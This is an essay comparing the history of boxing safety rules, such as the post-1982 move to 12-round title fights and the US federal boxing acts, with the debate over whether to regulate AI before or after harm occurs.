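# Safety rules made after deaths: boxing, other dangerous spectacles and the regulation of AI

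## Boxing, its regulators and the question for AI

One of the main disputes in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is whether governments should wait for AI to cause visible harm before they regulate it. People who would wait say that rules written in advance rest on guesses about a technology that keeps changing. People who would act early say that the first serious accident could be too large to learn from. AI's history is too short to settle the argument, so writers on both sides draw on older industries. The law-review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on the industrial revolution, and *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) draws on the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, uses the example of the man with a flag who once had to warn the public of approaching motor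 cars.

Professional boxing belongs in that group. It is a profitable business that has killed people in front of paying crowds for about three hundred years, and some of its safety rules were introduced after a particular death. Its regulators also work closely with the businesses they oversee, so its history bears on both how safety rules come about and how well they hold up.

### How a professional fight works

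A promoter is a business that finances a fight, signs the boxers, finds a venue, and sells tickets and broadcast rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Regulation of Professional Boxing in the United States* (2025), a briefing for American legislators, attributes promoters' power to the scarcity of title fights, for which boxers compete, and the lack of a central league. A promoter can therefore decide whom a boxer meets and whether he ever gets a chance at a title. Promoters have used that power to push boxers into exclusive contracts that many observers considered exploitative.

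Sanctioning bodies are private organisations that rank boxers and award world titles for a fee. The four main ones are the World Boxing Council (WBC), the World Boxing Association (WBA), the International Boxing Federation (IBF) and the World Boxing Organization (WBO). Their rankings are partly subjective and determine who may fight for a title, which gives these bodies their own leverage over boxers.

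In the United States, state and tribal commissions license boxers and supervise fights. Congress set minimum standards for the commissions in the Professional Boxing Safety Act of 1996 and the Muhammad Ali Boxing Reform Act of 2000. Before a fight, a doctor must examine both boxers and certify that they can safely compete. A physician must be on site, along with an ambulance or resuscitation equipment, and each boxer must have insurance for injuries in the match. The commission confirms that the boxers have passed their medical checks and looks up whether another state has suspended either of them. It also approves the referee and judges, who must first disclose what they will earn from the match. No federal agency runs this system. Several bills proposed a national boxing commission, but none became law. Former senators John McCain and Harry Reid were among those who doubted that the existing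 laws were properly enforced.

Most of this apparatus has no power to act once a bout begins. Da Broi, Al Awadhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The spectrum of acute and chronic consequences of neurotrauma* that the ringside doctor cannot intervene in a professional bout and that only the referee may stop it.

Broadcasters and ticket buyers pay the promoter, who pays each boxer a purse, and the boxer's manager takes a share of it. The promoter usually also pays for the doctors, the ambulance, the insurance and the officials. In a title fight the sanctioning body collects a fee, typically a share of the purse, and many states collect licence fees and a tax on tickets. Federal law bars commission members from accepting pay from the industry, which removes the most obvious route to a conflict of interest, but most of the people with a duty to protect the boxer are still paid, directly or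 indirectly, from the sale of the fight. The state also has its own reasons to want the fight. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Rosen Introduce Muhammad Ali Boxing Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, who co-sponsored the bill, described the sport as a staple that brings her state thousands of visitors and supports jobs.

President Trump signed that bill, the Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act, into law on 3 December 2026, the trade journalist Jason Cruz reported in *President officially signs Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act* (2026). The act lets a new kind of company, the unified boxing organisation, stage fights between boxers under contract to it, rank them and award them its own belts. One business can therefore be both promoter and sanctioning body. In *U.S. Senate passes Ali Act 100-0* (2026), Cruz compared this combination to a closed universe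 for boxers.

In exchange, the company takes on extra safety duties. The U.S. Senate's *Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a second ambulance and a second ringside doctor. A boxer who had been knocked out would need brain examinations before fighting again, and boxers aged 40 or over would need an additional physical. The company would cover these costs, pay boxers at least $200 for each scheduled round and charge them nothing for a title fight. An officer or employee who knowingly broke the conditions would risk up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $20,000, or both. State and tribal commissions would keep their supervisory role.

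Jake Paul, a boxer and promoter, went on television two days before the signing to ask for a veto. According to *Jake Paul Goes on NewsNation and Asks Trump Not to Sign* (2026), he praised the medical cover and minimum pay but warned that a company with its own league and titles could hold fighters to 18% of revenue. Although he has a commercial interest in the outcome, he identified the trade Congress made, which gave a promoter more power over its fighters in exchange for more spending on their safety.

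### What kills boxers

The leading cause of death in boxing is bleeding between the brain and the dura, the tough membrane that lines the skull, along with the brain swelling that accompanies it. Doctors call the bleed an acute subdural haematoma. A punch that lands off-centre, such as a hook to the temple, spins the head and stretches the bridging veins, which run from the brain's surface to the dura. If one of them tears, blood pools beneath the membrane. According to Da Broi and colleagues, athletes generally have less space between the brain and the dura than other people, so the pressure on the brain climbs faster. Such bleeds are extremely rare in American football, where collisions push the head more than they spin it.

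Death often comes some time after the decisive blow. Duk Koo Kim, the South Korean lightweight whose death in 1982 led to shorter title fights, lost consciousness several minutes after his bout ended. The largest list of ring deaths, the Velazquez collection, dates from the 1950s and now covers 2,076 deaths since 1720. In that list, the fatal event occurred in the ring in 80.4% of cases. In another 15.1% the boxer died within 24 hours of the bout, and in 4.3% later than that. A boxer who collapses in the ring can still survive for hours or days in hospital before dying.

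These figures are uncertain because the collection was built from magazine clippings, newspaper reports and medical articles, no authority ever checked it, and it probably omits deaths in unofficial bouts. It attributes only 54.6% of deaths to brain injury and more than a third to other causes. A separate count of 163 Australian deaths between 1832 and 2020 attributed 74.2% to brain injury. The medical explanation is better supported than any of these percentages.

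Boxing is unusual among dangerous businesses because injury is the point of the contest. A plane crash is a failure of the product an airline sells, but a boxer wins most decisively by leaving his opponent unable to get up. Da Broi and colleagues put knockouts at fewer than 5% of professional bouts, yet 65.2% of the deaths in the Velazquez collection followed one. They conclude that the sport must accept some level of brain injury because injury is inherent to it. A regulator can shorten fights, screen boxers and press referees to step in sooner, but each measure removes a little of what the audience paid for, which gives the promoter a reason to resist.

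Boxing also causes a slower kind of harm. By one estimate, up to 40% of retired American professionals have symptoms of chronic brain injury, and dementia affects roughly 20% of professional boxers. These conditions appear years after the last fight and seldom make headlines. If deaths drive the sport's rules, these conditions may have influenced them less, even though they affect more boxers.

### How an accident becomes a rule

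An incident-driven rule is a safety rule that an authority adopts in response to an accident or death. Authorities around the world tightened airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example. Many accidents produce no new rule, and political scientists have spent four decades trying to explain why only some accidents lead to one.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes a known problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland gave the idea its most careful treatment in *After Disaster*. By his definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates, the event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same moment. Birkland called such events *potential* focusing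 events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger closely fits the idea of a focusing event. Millions of schoolchildren watched it break apart live, and a presidential commission was at work within days. The commission found that engineers had warned of the danger and NASA had gone ahead anyway, so the disaster drew attention to a problem that already existed. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it built up over time and experts had expected something like it. By the same reasoning, a boxer's death on live television would be a focusing event, but a retired boxer's dementia, which develops slowly, would not.

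Attention alone does not produce a law. John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, argued that three separate streams run through politics. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a problem stream, in which people come to see a condition as something government should fix; a policy stream, in which experts and officials develop proposals; and a politics stream, which consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. A law can pass during a policy window, the short period when the three streams meet.

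The Exxon Valdez oil spill opened a window for policy change. According to Birkland, outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to less concrete change, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power had already hardened. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but do not often change policy, partly because rival groups offer competing accounts of the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows open and most close before anyone uses them.

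Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the people it is meant to protect. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article. He argued that the industry often wants the regulation from the start, for instance to keep out competitors, which is a stronger claim than the modern term suggests.

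Stigler's best example looks like a safety measure. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to spare the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler compared the states statistically and found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks these three factors accounted for about half of the variation. Road quality did count, so the limits reflected the public interest as well as the organised interests of farmers and railways.

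### Four answers

Most positions on when to regulate AI come down to one of four:

- Governments should regulate after harm has been shown, because only then do they know which risks are real and which remedies fit.
- Governments should regulate before the first disaster, because some harms are foreseeable and may be too severe to undo.
- Governments should prepare rules now and pass them after an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm or nearly did, because only then will the political will exist.
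- Governments should leave safety to the industry, because the companies understand their own systems best and can change their practices faster than a legislature can.

Each of these depends on facts that boxing can help to check. Waiting for harm before regulating makes sense if deaths reliably lead to rules that work. It looks much worse if decades of deaths passed without a response, or if the eventual rule addressed the wrong cause. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) concedes that there are no statistics on AI catastrophes that have never happened, but argues that a disaster can be predictable even when it would be the first of its kind. Boxing has had too many deaths to be a good test of that argument, but it is a better test of whether people act on a well-known danger.

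One difficulty with acting early is knowing what to require. AEI's essay suggests that regulators will probably fall back on tools that worked for other technologies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because some dangerous capabilities may emerge only after release, and that rules should also cover development. The plan to hold rules ready for an incident depends on Kingdon's policy window opening and on someone having a sound proposal ready when it does. The quality of boxing's rule changes depended on the proposals that happened to be available.

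Self-regulation requires the most restraint from those who would lose the most by being cautious. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites Facebook, which repeatedly assured regulators that it protected privacy and then failed to prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million users. Boxing's private bodies, by comparison, did sometimes act before any government. The WBC cut its title fights from fifteen rounds to twelve in 1983, though no legislature had required it to.

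## Ring deaths and the rules that followed

Accounts of boxing's safety rules usually link each reform to a death. Some of these links are well supported, and the one to Duk Koo Kim's death is the best documented. For others, there is little evidence beyond the rule having come after the death.

### Prize fighting, 1743 to 1901

The earliest written rules came from Jack Broughton, a London champion who ran his own fighting venue. In 1741 he beat George Stevenson, a coachman, who by the usual account later died of his injuries. Broughton issued seven rules on 16 August 1743, and histories of boxing attribute them to his remorse.

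The evidence for that is thin. The rules came about two years after the fight but within months of the opening of Broughton's new amphitheatre, where they were to apply. They also suit a man running a business. One rule forbids hitting a man who is down or seizing him below the waist. The others mostly settle who may stand on the stage, how umpires decide disputes and how the fighters divide the money. A man lost only if he failed to return to a mark in the middle of the stage within half a minute, or if his own second gave up for him, so nothing limited the length of a fight.

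Fighters went on dying under this code. Simon Byrne died in 1833 after more than three hours in the ring with James Burke. Burke was tried and acquitted, and the rules did not change until 1838, after William Phelps, a fighter from Brighton, died following a bout with Owen Swift, who had already killed another opponent. The new code, which became the London Prize Ring Rules, banned butting, gouging and kicking. It also required a fighter to walk to the mark without help, whereas before his seconds could carry him there. The link with the death is more convincing here, because this requirement ended a practice that had kept helpless men fighting, but it came five years after Byrne's death had exposed the same danger.

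The code that did most to shape modern boxing was not a response to a death. John Graham Chambers, who organised amateur sports competitions, drafted it, and the Marquess of Queensberry lent his name to it in 1867. It introduced gloves, three-minute rounds with a minute's rest, and a ten-second count for a fallen boxer, and it banned wrestling. Chambers wanted a form of boxing that respectable amateurs could practise, at a time when prize fighting was illegal and the police broke up fights.

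Gloves did not stop the deaths. In December 1897 Walter Croot, a London bantamweight, died after a knockout in the last round of a title fight at the National Sporting Club, a private club. *A Knock-Out Blow* (1897), an article in the medical weekly *The Hospital*, described how Croot took a punch to the stomach and another to the chin, fell backwards on his head and never woke up. The post-mortem found a fracture at the base of the skull, which either the punch or the fall could have caused. The article accepted the verdict of accidental death but raised the concern that a losing boxer could still win at any moment with a knockout, which encouraged violence towards the end of a match. It took no position on whether the sport should permit such a blow.

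No rule change is firmly linked to Croot's death. After another boxer died at the National Sporting Club in 1901, prosecutors charged his opponent and several club officials, and a jury acquitted them. In practice, the verdict gave English boxing more legal protection, but boxers still faced much the same danger.

### Paret, Moore and the Senate, 1930 to 1964

American boxing had famous deaths before television. Sports Illustrated's *Then All the Joy Turned To Sorrow* (1982) recalled two. Frankie Campbell died after fighting Max Baer in San Francisco in 1930, and Jimmy Doyle died 17 hours after a welterweight title fight with Sugar Ray Robinson in Cleveland in 1947. When asked at the hearing into Doyle's death whether he had known that Doyle was in trouble, Robinson answered, "They pay me to get them in trouble." Neither death led to shorter title fights.

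In October 1944, the New Zealand Boxing Association voted down a proposal from Wellington to cut professional championship bouts from 15 rounds to 12, the Auckland Star's *Boxing Affairs* (1944) reported. New Zealand had no private promoters, so profit does not obviously explain the vote. The association's president told the same meeting that its members had a duty to keep the sport alive.

Benny Paret's fatal fight reached a far larger audience because ABC televised it live. On 24 March 1962 he defended his welterweight title against Emile Griffith at Madison Square Garden in New York. In the twelfth round Griffith trapped him in a corner and hit him repeatedly before the referee, Ruby Goldstein, stepped in. Paret never regained consciousness and died ten days later. He had been badly knocked out in another title fight three and a half months earlier, and New York's boxing commission had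 let him box again. Governor Nelson Rockefeller set up a commission to investigate the death and the sport. New York did not ban boxing, and title fights stayed at 15 rounds.

Almost exactly a year later, on 21 March 1963, Davey Moore lost his featherweight title to Sugar Ramos at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles. Moore's neck struck the lowest rope as he fell. He gave interviews in his dressing room, then lapsed into a coma and died four days after the fight. California's governor, Pat Brown, called for a ban on professional boxing, but the state did not adopt one. Boxing histories usually credit Moore's death with the change from three ring ropes to four. That is plausible, since a rope caused the injury, but commissions made such changes one by one, so the change has no single date.

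Both men died while the United States Senate was investigating boxing. Senator Estes Kefauver held the first of four hearings on the mafia's role in the sport in June 1960, nearly two years before Paret's last fight, and the hearings ran until 1964. Federal prosecutors had already broken up the International Boxing Club, which had taken control of elite boxing, and Kefauver's witnesses described how organised crime had spread through the sport. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people pressed Congress to create a national body to govern boxing, but Congress passed no law. Money from larger companies eventually pushed the mafia out.

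The hearings were already under way when Paret and Moore died, so the deaths did not cause them. By Kingdon's account of how laws pass, boxing had the public's attention and a proposal, and only the political will was missing.

### Duk Koo Kim, November 1982

Kim challenged Ray Mancini for the WBA lightweight title on 13 November 1982, outdoors at Caesars Palace in Las Vegas. About 6,500 people watched from the stands, and CBS showed the fight live. Kim, who had never boxed in North America, earned $20,000. Mancini, an American whose style made him popular on television, was guaranteed $250,000 against 45% of the gross revenue.

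For nine rounds Mancini and Kim stood close and traded punches on fairly even terms. In the tenth the referee, Richard Green, took a point from Kim for holding and hitting. A left hook buckled Kim's knees in the eleventh. Early in the thirteenth Mancini landed a run of punches that most accounts put at 39. Kim stayed on his feet and hit back, and according to Boxing Only's *Ray Mancini vs Deuk Koo Kim*, Sugar Ray Leonard, who was commentating for CBS, thought the round competitive. Leonard's view partly defends Green's decision to let the fight continue, since Green also had to judge from what he could see.

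In the fourteenth round, Mancini hit Kim with two right hands. Kim fell hard on his back and head, then pulled himself up by the ropes. Green, the referee, looked at his eyes and legs and stopped the fight 19 seconds into the round. Kim collapsed shortly afterwards. By the time an ambulance left with him, he was taking four breaths a minute.

A neurosurgeon, Lonnie Hammargren, operated for two and a half hours and removed a blood clot of 100 cubic centimetres, a little under half a cup. The bleeding was fresh, and Hammargren concluded that Kim had not come into the fight injured and that a single punch had torn a blood vessel. He thought nobody could have fought as Kim did in the thirteenth round with a clot already on his brain.

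Accounts disagree about whether Kim died on 17 or 18 November. Denise Grady's account in *Discover* magazine explains the difference. Tests after the operation showed no brain activity, and under Nevada law Kim was legally dead on 17 November. The hospital turned off his respirator on 18 November, and his heart stopped within minutes.

The promoters' side disagreed immediately about how to respond. Bob Arum, who co-promoted the fight, called for headgear and thicker gloves and wanted to suspend boxing for a few months while a medical panel studied it, but the sport continued without a break. Mancini's manager, Dave Wolf, thought there was nothing for a panel to find, because he believed the equipment had been sound and the referee had not let the fight go too far.

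The first rule came from the WBC, which had nothing to do with the fight. On 9 December, 22 days after Kim's legal death, it announced that its title fights would last 12 rounds from 1 January 1983. It also provided for standing eight counts, in which the referee pauses the action to check a boxer who is in trouble but has not fallen. The WBA, which had sanctioned Kim's fight, kept 15 rounds.

The WBC's president, José Sulaimán, said that his organisation had considered the measures for years. The speed of the announcement supports him, and the idea dated back at least 38 years, to the New Zealand vote. He did have a motive to say so, since a rule that looks long considered is easier to defend than one drafted in three weeks. If he was right, Kim's death made it possible to adopt a shelved proposal.

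Sulaimán's stated reason was that Kim would have lived if the fight had ended after 12 rounds. That may well be true of Kim, since Hammargren found that a late punch did the damage, but it was weak as a general argument. Sports Illustrated (1983) counted 645 documented deaths since 1918, only 13 of them after fights that went past the twelfth round. Of the other 632 men who died, 190 were amateurs, who boxed three rounds or fewer.

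In a column on the WBC's reforms, José Sulaimán's son Mauricio, who now runs the organization, credited the rule to studies showing that dehydration and fatigue become dangerous after 30 minutes of fighting. Thirty minutes is ten three-minute rounds, so taken literally the studies supported a shorter limit than the one his father chose.

Some boxing writers doubt that safety was the motive. Frank Lotierzo wrote that he did not think anyone knew the real reason for the change. Sceptics often point to television. With rests, a 15-round fight takes 59 minutes, which is awkward for an hour-long slot with advertisements, while a 12-round fight takes 47. This explains why broadcasters would have welcomed the change, but not why the WBC announced it that December.

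### From fifteen rounds to twelve

Sources also give different years for the change to 12 rounds, mainly because each body made it separately. The WBC's limit took effect on 1 January 1983. *Boxer to lose title?* (The Press, 1984) put it a year earlier, which must be a mistake, since Kim was still alive then. The WBA followed in October 1987. The IBF voted for 12 rounds in June 1988 but kept staging 15-round title fights for almost three months. The WBO, founded in 1988, never allowed more than 12.

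The delay had a good deal to do with Marvin Hagler, who held both the WBC and WBA middleweight titles in 1983 and liked fighting 15 rounds. The WBC insisted on 12 for his defence against Wilford Scypion. The WBA accepted 12 for that fight in return for control of Hagler's next two defences, which Sulaimán, the WBC's president, agreed could last 15. He made this exception to his own safety rule within five months of its start date.

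Hagler refused the shorter distance anyway. A hastily formed offshoot of the United States Boxing Association offered to sanction 15 rounds, and he fought on those terms in Providence on 27 May, stopping Scypion in the fourth. That offshoot became the IBF. The WBC first offered to certify the 15 rounds, then decided to treat the bout as a non-title fight, which let Hagler keep its belt. It did not vote to strip him until October 1984, after another defence over 15 rounds. He was WBC champion again by the following April, when he fought Thomas Hearns in a bout scheduled for 12 rounds.

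*Michael Spinks stepping down* (The Press, 1985) reports that the WBC's medical committee recommended 12 rounds for all title fights in October 1985. The committee's joint president, the British doctor Adrian Whiteson, said the benefit had been demonstrated. The other bodies ignored the recommendation at first. In April 1986 Michael Spinks and Larry Holmes fought for the IBF heavyweight title over 15 rounds in Las Vegas, the city where Kim had died.

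Some public and national regulators were firmer. The British Boxing Board of Control, which licenses boxing in Britain, refused to supervise 15-round bouts. Lloyd Honeyghan held the IBF and WBC welterweight titles, but only the WBC title was at stake when he fought in London in October 1987, according to Boxing News' *Jorge Vaca controversially takes the WBC welterweight title from Lloyd Honeyghan*. The Board's power to withhold permission for a fight had more effect on the IBF's 15-round rule in Britain than the memory of Kim's death did.

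A fight worth $35 million led to the end of 15-round title bouts. Mike Tyson, who held all three bodies' heavyweight titles, was due to meet Spinks in Atlantic City on 27 June 1988. Early that month the IBF voted to move to 12 rounds, but the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the decision would not cover this bout. The IBF then threatened to take Tyson's title if he fought over any distance other than 15 rounds. The WBA and WBC called 15 rounds unsafe and wanted 12. The IBF was suing both rivals, Tyson's manager and New Jersey's boxing commissioner, Larry Hazzard, in federal court.

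Three days before the fight, the IBF gave in and agreed to 12 rounds. Its president, Bob Lee, said the exception served the public, which wanted an undisputed champion. He added, "We didn't do it in the best interests of boxing." Deseret News' *IBF gives in, agrees that Tyson-Spinks will last 12 rounds* reported that Tyson's manager gave much of the credit to Hazzard and the judge.

According to a fan list on BoxingScene's *Last 15 Round Championship Bout* page, the last 15-round world title fight under a major body took place in Thailand on 29 August 1988, five years and nine months after Kim died. The list also includes minor title fights over 15 rounds in Colorado as late as December 1993.

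In 2025 the WBA's president, Gilberto Jesús Mendoza, suggested bringing back 15 rounds for undisputed title fights, and the WBO champion Teófimo López supported him. Premier Boxing Vault reported that the WBC and WBO rejected the idea, while the IBF had said it found no medical evidence against 15 rounds. In *Why restore 15 rounds?*, Henson recorded an objection from Mig Elorde, a former title challenger who sits on the WBC's ratings committee. Elorde argued that boxers preparing for 15 rounds would spar more, when most already spar three times a week, so part of the extra damage would happen in the gym.

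### The campaign for a ban

Doctors called for boxing to be abolished rather than made safer. The British Medical Association voted to campaign for abolition in the summer of 1982, some months before Kim's fight. In January 1983 George Lundberg, editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, wrote that civilised countries should ban the sport. The World Medical Association took the same position later that year. The American Medical Association at first preferred tighter supervision, but called for abolition at the end of 1984.

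The doctors' case relied heavily on slow brain damage, which changing the length of title fights would not eliminate. Kim's death drew attention to the argument, but it had been made before he died and applied equally to boxers who retired in apparent health. Grady described three camps after every publicised death: people who wanted a ban, people who thought boxers knew the risks and had a right to take them, and a middle group that wanted better rules. Neither Britain nor the United States banned the sport. In 1983 members of the House of Representatives held hearings on a bill to create an advisory commission on boxing, but it did not become law.

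The proposal that succeeded required the least change from the industry. It kept the fights, the belts and the fees, and shortened a fight by at most nine minutes.

### The federal act of 1996

The events that led to the Professional Boxing Safety Act began with a bad decision by the judges, not a death. In February 1992 James Toney kept his IBF middleweight title against Dave Tiberi on a split decision that many viewers thought absurd. Tiberi came from Delaware, as did Senator William Roth, who sat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee. Roth's inquiry first looked at corruption and the conduct of the sanctioning bodies, and it drew attention to how much medical protection varied between states.

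Senator John McCain introduced a bill on the narrower subject of safety early in 1995. That May Jimmy Garcia, a Colombian super featherweight, died after a title fight at Caesars Palace, where Kim had also fought. Garcia's death may have helped the bill pass, but it came too late to have prompted it. President Clinton signed the act in October 1996. The Congressional Research Service attributes the act to renewed interest in Congress and hearings on the state of the sport, and says its purpose was to correct uneven health and safety standards. The Muhammad Ali Act of 2000 dealt mainly with exploitative contracts and was not a response to a particular death.

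The first federal boxing safety law came fourteen years after Kim's death. If any one incident prompted it, it was a dispute over a fight's scoring.

### Tokyo, August 2025

On 2 August 2025, two 28-year-old boxers suffered fatal brain bleeds in separate bouts on the same card at Korakuen Hall in Tokyo. Shigetoshi Kotari collapsed after fighting 12 rounds to a draw for an Oriental and Pacific Boxing Federation (OPBF) title, and died on 8 August. Hiromasa Urakawa lost by knockout in the eighth round and died on 9 August.

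The Japan Boxing Commission, which supervises professional boxing in the country, responded within days by cutting OPBF title fights from 12 rounds to 10. It also promised to look at how boxers lose weight before a fight, because dehydration may make the brain more vulnerable. The shorter limit addressed only one of the two deaths, since it would have changed nothing for Urakawa.

The limit has held so far. Takerō Kitano beat Joseph Sumabon over ten rounds for the OPBF minimumweight title at Korakuen Hall on 3 December 2026, and an OPBF middleweight title fight that night also went ten rounds, according to Boxerbook's *Takerō Kitano vs. Joseph Sumabon* (2026). World title fights are still set at 12 rounds.

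### Do rules come only after publicised deaths?

Not all boxing rules were made in response to deaths. The Queensberry code and the two federal acts were not, and neither were the Unified Rules of the Association of Boxing Commissions, a coalition that state commissions formed in the 1980s. The Unified Rules govern most bouts in the United States and grew out of the states' need to agree with each other. In 1998 the association dropped the standing eight count, one of the two safety measures that the WBC had announced after Kim's death, because it believed the pause favoured the boxer who was being hurt.

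Other changes came from doctors, courts or commerce. In 2021 the World Boxing Council (WBC) shortened its lesser title fights on medical advice. The WBC also lists among its reforms the weigh-in a day before the fight, which it says answered a pattern of fatal accidents, though it doesn't name a specific one. In Britain, Michael Watson survived a severe brain injury in a televised fight with Chris Eubank in 1991 and sued the British Boxing Board of Control. The Court of Appeal held in 2000 that the Board had owed him proper ringside resuscitation. The extra ambulance and doctor in the American act of 2026 were part of a bargain over who may control a title.

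There is less evidence for the opposite claim, that a publicised death reliably brings a rule. By Grady's count, Kim was the sixth boxer to die in 1982 and the 353rd since 1945. Most of the other deaths led to no rule change. Television coverage did not guarantee a response either. Maxim Dadashev, a Russian, died in July 2019 after a fight in Maryland that ESPN carried. His trainer had pleaded with him to quit, then stopped the fight at the end of the eleventh round. Hugo Santillán of Argentina died the same week. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio service, published an essay on whether boxing had just seen the next fight that would change it, but no change on the scale of the 12-round limit followed.

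Publicity does seem to speed up the response. The two quickest responses on record, the WBC's in 1982 and Japan's in 2025, both followed deaths that made international news, and in both cases a sporting body could act without a legislature. Both responses cut the number of rounds, which an official can change with one announcement and check with a clock. Paret's death doesn't fit this pattern well, because few boxing deaths have had a larger audience, yet it led to an inquiry rather than a quick rule change.

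The table gives the delay from each death to the rule that people most often connect with it.

| Death | Who saw it | Rule connected with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Stevenson, 1741 | Paying crowd in London | Broughton's rules, 1743 (doubtful link) | About 2 years |
| William Phelps, 1838 | Crowd at an illegal fight | London Prize Ring Rules | Months |
| Walter Croot, 1897 | Members of a private club | None firmly linked | None |
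| Benny Paret, 1962 | Live national television | State inquiry, no general rule | None |
| Davey Moore, 1963 | Stadium crowd in Los Angeles | Fourth ring rope (probable link) | Varied by commission |
| Duk Koo Kim, 1982 | 6,500 spectators, live on CBS | 12-round title fights: WBC | 22 days to announce, 45 to take effect |
| | | 12-round title fights: WBA | 4 years 11 months |
| | | 12-round title fights: IBF | 5 years 6 months to the vote |
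| Jimmy Garcia, 1995 | Las Vegas crowd | Federal act of 1996 (bill came first) | 17 months |
| Shigetoshi Kotari and Hiromasa Urakawa, 2025 | Tokyo crowd | 10-round OPBF title fights | Days |

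## The case for regulating after harm has been shown

The WBC shortened its title fights because one man had died after a punch in a late round. Even that rule came too soon by the standard of people who want governments to wait for evidence. Sports Illustrated's count, which showed that few ring deaths followed the longest fights, appeared after the WBC had acted.

In *Rules for Robots* (2023), James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulator should first demonstrate that a problem exists, then define the outcome it wants, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them by their costs and benefits. He says the problem should be "substantial and typically systemic, rather than merely anecdotal", and the regulator should know its cause. He uses the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!", borrowed from William Reilly,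 a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, to describe the usual practice.

### Why its supporters would wait

People who favour waiting mainly argue that legislators who act before any harm has occurred have to guess which harm will come. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation and do not themselves favour waiting, give an example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). Early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of boilers exploding. AEI's essay predicts that regulators will focus on familiar dangers and use familiar tools.

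Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, applied this argument to AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a commercial interest he did not have then. His example was continual learning, an AI system's ability to pick up new skills while it works. He did not want to write laws that assumed how developers would achieve it. They might give a model a much longer working memory, and the rules would then need little change. Or the model might permanently alter itself as it learns, which would create quite different risks. For instance, a test before release would reveal much less about how the model behaves a month later.

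California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced AI models, shows how quickly a guess about which models to regulate can go wrong. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that by early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under that many operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3% of the threshold to train R1, which outscored models that had led the field a few months earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but it would have missed both models. Early drafting was only part of the problem, because a previous version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, and legislators removed that clause under pressure from the industry.

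A wrong rule also does harm that is easy to overlook. Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. He blames Europe's precautionary rules on genetically modified crops for delaying it. The economist John Cochrane made the same complaint about nuclear power on a Cato Institute podcast in 2026. Nobody can name the children who went without the rice, so such harm rarely becomes a focusing event.

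Bad rules also tend to last. In Ball's words, "regulation invites path dependency". He worried that early rules could make it harder to release open AI models, which might turn out to be the best protection against a few companies holding too much power. He said he might be wrong about open models, and gave that uncertainty as a reason to wait before regulating.

The man with the red flag, a favourite example on this side, is better evidence that bad rules last than that rules made before harm are guesses. *Boiler Wrecks* draws on the parliamentary debates of 1865, when members had already heard of fatal accidents involving steam engines of up to 14 tons on narrow lanes. Parliament was therefore responding to harm that had occurred. Its mistake was to keep the same rules, including a limit of two miles an hour in towns, until 1896, although the cars of the 1880s and 1890s were much lighter.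 Carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for the restrictions, much as railways lobbied for the truck limits Stigler studied.

Supporters of waiting think existing laws still restrain firms in the meantime. Broughel points out that laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI, and he expects firms to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. People injured by a product can sue, and the risk of paying damages gives its maker a reason to be careful. An insurer that would have to pay those damages has a reason to inspect the product and charge more if it is dangerous. Unlike a general rule, liability and insurance adjust to each firm, and they don't require lawmakers to predict the accident.

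The last argument is about consent. Ball thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with officials responding to needs that people feel. He would have to be much more confident in a forecast to impose it on other people than to bet his own money on it. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* holds that people should be free to try everything and that government should step in "only if actual harm to others is proven". It argues that Britain did this with cars, passing a drink-driving law in 1925 and introducing driving tests in 1934, when cars were already popular.

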